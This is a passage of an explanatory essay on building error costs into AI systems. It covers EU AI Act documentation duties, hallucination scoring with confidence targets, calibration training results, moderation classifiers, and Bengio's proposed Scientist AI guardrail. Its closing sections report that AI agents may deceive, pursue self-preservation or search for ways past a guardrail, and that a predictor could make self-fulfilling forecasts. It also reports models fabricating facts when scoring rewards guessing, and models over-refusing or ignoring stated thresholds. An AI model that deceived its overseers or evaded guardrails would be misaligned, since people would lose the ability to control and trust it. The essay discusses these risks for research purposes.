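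These duties cover error costs better when the costs are built into training than when they are applied at decision time. A provider that trains on log loss can truthfully write that its system optimises for accurate probabilities. If the hospital then chooses a threshold of 0.10, the provider's documentation could be complete without that number, even though it determines who gets treated. The duty to describe changes covers only changes that the provider makes. If the provider supplied a default threshold, that would be easier to count as a classification choice.

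Patients and loan applicants won't normally see these files either. The files are meant to let national authorities and the bodies that certify products check that a system complies. Smaller companies can use a simplified form. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request the files through the supervising authority when they need them for their work.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as many medical devices.

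Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, and so are new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private hospital that installs an X-ray model in 2027 could therefore use it for years without the Act requiring its maker to document the error costs behind it. The hospital can record its own threshold and the reasons for it at any time.

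## Does the same choice arise in training language models?

Some errors made by language models, the programs behind chatbots, are also worse than others. A model that doesn't know someone's date of birth can say so or invent one, and an invented date usually does more harm than no answer. Developers can build that harm into training by penalising wrong answers. They can also train the model to state its confidence accurately and let users decide how much confidence is enough.

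### When it pays to answer

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models invent facts partly because the usual tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests it reviews give no credit for "I don't know". These tests also don't penalize wrong answers, so a model that always guesses will outscore one that admits what it doesn't know.

They propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in each question, together with the scoring. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

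*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

The expected score from answering is above zero only when *p* is above *t*. At a target of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). At 80% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, the expected score is −0.2, so it should decline. This is the same threshold formula as before, with a wrong answer as the false positive and a needless "I don't know" as the false negative.

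Using one penalty throughout training builds a single cost ratio into the model, much like the weight of 9 in the pneumonia example. If each question states its target instead, users can read the ratio and change it without retraining, although the model still has to apply it correctly. Kalai and colleagues argue that one model could then be the best at every target. If the penalty is unstated, no model can be best for every penalty unless it is always right.

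In a follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on 4,326 factual questions. The models declined to answer more often as the stated target rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

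The scoring also affected whether a safeguard looked worthwhile. The researchers had each model answer twice and decline if its answers conflicted. On an ordinary test, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, the same safeguard raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a target, so developers still have to choose a default, which sets a cost ratio.

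### One penalty for all of training

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a single penalty for wrong answers into reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model generates several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Right answers earn 1, declining to answer earns 0 and wrong answers earn −1, so answering has a higher expected score than declining when the model's confidence is above 50%.

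One of the models the researchers trained was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that could consult retrieved documents. Before training, it answered 48.8% of the test questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly. Afterwards, it answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% wrongly, and declined the rest. When the researchers instead scored declining the same as a wrong answer, accuracy reached 60.3%, but 39.5% of the answers were wrong and the model almost never declined.

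The training also reduced the share of wrong answers on new tasks, from 49.0% to 14.9% on questions that require combining several facts and from 16.3% to 12.7% on school mathematics problems. But the model sometimes declined questions it could have answered. When a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, had no documents to consult, its average share of wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its share of right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

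Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for declining. If that reward is *r*, answering has the higher expected reward when *p* − (1 − *p*) > *r*, or when confidence is above (1 + *r*)/2. The table gives their results for Llama per 100 questions and the scores those results would get under three penalties for a wrong answer.

| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty 1/3 | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
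|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 48.7 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 50.1 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 45.2 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance, but their main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1. For a user who considers a wrong answer 3 times as bad as a needless refusal, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 is the best of the three. That user would need either that model or a way to measure the confidence of the one trained with a reward of 0.

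### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and a confidence, *q*, between 0 and 1. The model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is *p*, and the expected reward is then

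*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

The reward is therefore highest when the model picks the answer most likely to be right and states the true probability that it is right. If the reward were the Brier score alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong with a stated confidence of 0. Keeping the reward for correctness but replacing the Brier score with log loss would cause a similar problem. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer.

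Using Qwen2.5 7B, Damani and colleagues compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training questions | Test questions | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with Brier score | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
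| Multi-step factual | Same kind | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Multi-step factual | Six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Rewarding accurate confidence hardly affected accuracy and greatly improved calibration. Brier scores improved in all four comparisons. But on unfamiliar kinds of questions, the stated confidence was still off by more than 20 percentage points on average. If the model is overconfident by that much, a user who trusts answers with confidence above 75% will accept many that are right only about 60% of the time. On unfamiliar questions, the confidences the model gave to contradictory answers also sometimes added up to more than 100%.

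A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right, came close to these results, with calibration errors of 0.07 on familiar factual questions and 0.24 on new ones. This method requires running a second large model but leaves the first unchanged.

### Can one model follow any stated target?

In principle, developers could train a single model to follow whatever target the user states. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers drew a random target for each training question, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty to match. The trained model declined to answer about as often regardless of the target.

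He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace this failure to a routine step in the training algorithm, which divides the rewards for each question by their spread. Suppose the model tries a question eight times, answering wrongly four times and declining four times. Each wrong answer earns −1 at a target of 0.5 and −9 at a target of 0.9. After the algorithm subtracts the average and divides by the spread, a wrong answer counts as −1 and declining as +1 at both targets, so the difference between the penalties is lost.

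He and colleagues removed the division and reduced the rewards at high targets to keep very large penalties from dominating training. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model went from declining about 19% of questions to declining about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, which was still below the highest target.

They also compared their method with that of Damani and colleagues, using an external rule that accepts an answer only if its stated confidence reaches the target. The two methods train on closely related costs. Multiplying Kalai and colleagues' scoring by 1 − *t* gives an answer a score of 1 − *t* if it is right and −*t* if it is wrong. He and colleagues prove that the reward with the Brier score is twice the average of this score over all targets, much as the Brier score averages the costs of doctors with different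 thresholds.

Neither method was consistently better. With 30 billion parameters, the model that applied the target itself scored 0.261 across all test questions, against 0.236 for stated confidence with an external rule. With 4 billion, the external rule scored higher, 0.235 to 0.214. The model that stated its confidence used only multiples of 0.1, so its users couldn't distinguish a target of 0.81 from one of 0.89. On a set of obscure factual questions, the accuracy of both larger models fell short of the target by about 37 percentage points on average.

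#### Stated targets without special training

Models that haven't had this training may ignore the target. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a target of 0.75, telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. An auditor who saw only the 91% might have thought the models were following a strict threshold.

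Models can fail in this way even when they have information about their own confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o's calibrated confidence was a far better predictor than question difficulty of whether it would decline to answer. But Moon cites a finding by Kumaran and colleagues that GPT-4o declined 47% of questions even at a stated threshold of 10%. A model can therefore use its confidence without using the threshold it was given.

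Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model, by asking each model whether its answer was correct, recalibrating the probability of a "yes" and keeping only answers whose probability was above the target. The models then answered 46% of questions at a target of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5, they earned about 18 points per 100 questions under Kalai and colleagues' scoring, compared with 5 for the "I abstain" instruction. At 0.75, the difference was too small to be clear. When Moon recalibrated the probabilities on one set of questions and applied them to another set about different facts, the models scored worse at 0.75 than if they had declined every question.

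Training a model to follow the threshold was also fragile. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on targets of 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but 17% at the more lenient target of 0.3. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but more than 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words". Training on four targets instead of two put the answer rates in the right order, but the added sentence still had the same effect. Moon did not use He and colleagues' training method, which may be more robust.

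Evidence also supports building a single penalty into training. Mohamadi and colleagues trained models for one penalty each, and Moon notes that these models did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high. A company whose error costs are high and unlikely to change might reasonably prefer such a model, provided it records the penalty used in training.

### Classifiers that screen messages

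Companies also use models to detect content such as threats or instructions for making weapons. In the most traditional design, developers label many examples according to one policy and train a classifier to output "allow" or "block". It can be fast and accurate, but training fixes both the policy and the cost of errors, so changing either may mean relabelling the examples and retraining.

If the classifier outputs a calibrated probability that a message is a threat, a school forum and a forum for crime writers can each apply their own threshold. But if the school decides to ban insults as well, changing the threshold won't help, because the classifier estimates only the probability of a threat.

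A newer design lets operators change the policy itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models that read an operator's written policy each time they classify a message. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that operators can update their rules in hours instead of weeks. On OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, the larger model was 46.3% accurate, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. TechInformed reports that large classifiers trained on labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks, and that the new models may be too slow or expensive to run on every message.

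The models also write out their reasoning, which could help an auditor see how they interpreted a rule. However, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) lists hallucinated reasoning among the safety challenges, so auditors need to check the decisions as well as the reasoning.

A written policy makes it easy to see what counts as a violation, but not how much worse it is to miss one than to block a harmless message. An operator could add "block the message if you are at least 20% sure", but Moon's results are a good reason to test whether that instruction has any effect. To control both the rules and the relative weight of the two errors, an operator would need a model that reads the policy and returns a calibrated probability that a message violates it.

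### Where the comparison with classifiers breaks down

Unlike a model that predicts whether a patient has pneumonia, a language model determines which claim it will be judged on. If it is uncertain about a birthday, it can answer "sometime in autumn" instead of "30 September" and be right far more often. A confidence target doesn't set how precise an answer has to be, so whoever grades the answers has to decide that, and the right standard depends on what the user needs.

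Longer answers also contain many claims. Suppose a biography makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is about 36%, so at a target of 0.75 the model should decline to write it, even though 19 of the claims would be right on average. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring does not account for the size of errors. In their 2026 paper, they note that overstating how many people a lift can carry is worse than a small mistake in helping a student.

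The gap is widest when a model acts for someone. An AI agent told to free up space on a company's server could delete old files, compress them, buy more storage or ask what to keep. Each action has many possible consequences, including some that nobody has thought of, so a table with two actions and two outcomes can't describe the costs. In theory, the company could still keep prediction and values separate by giving every outcome a probability and a cost, but it can't list them all, so the agent has to get some general sense of what matters from its training or its instructions.

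### Advanced AI that only predicts

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a similar separation for the most advanced systems. They warn that AI agents may deceive people or pursue goals nobody gave them, such as self-preservation. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would explain the world and answer questions with an explicit measure of uncertainty, without pursuing goals of its own. People could use it for research, including on AI safety, or as a guardrail that checks what AI agents are about to do.

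Such a guardrail could estimate the probability that an action would cause serious harm and block the action if the probability was above a threshold. People could then discuss and change the threshold without retraining the predictor. But they would still have to decide what counts as serious harm, and Rudner's question of how accurate the probabilities need to be would matter far more than it does for an X-ray model.

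Very small probabilities are hard to check. If people accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe, they treat the catastrophe as 999,999 times as bad as needlessly blocking an action. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a million, they would need to see about 3 million independent approved actions with no catastrophe. An agent that searches for ways past the guardrail could also find actions whose risk the predictor underestimates, so good results on ordinary actions would offer limited reassurance.

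A threshold for single actions doesn't limit the total risk either. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of serious harm, the chance of at least one serious harm is about 63%. The guardrail would have to account for whole plans and the number of agents running, which requires much harder predictions.

It is also unclear whether a powerful predictor would remain harmless. If people act on its forecasts, it could score well by making self-fulfilling ones. For example, a forecast that a bank will probably fail could cause customers to withdraw their money and so make the bank fail. Developers could reduce this incentive by training the predictor only on events that its forecasts couldn't have influenced, but they would still need to test how it behaved in use.

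Someone could turn the predictor into part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and having another program carry out that action. Companies have strong commercial reasons to do this, because customers often want a task done, not just a forecast. Bengio and colleagues expect some developers to build agents despite the risks, so they also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail.
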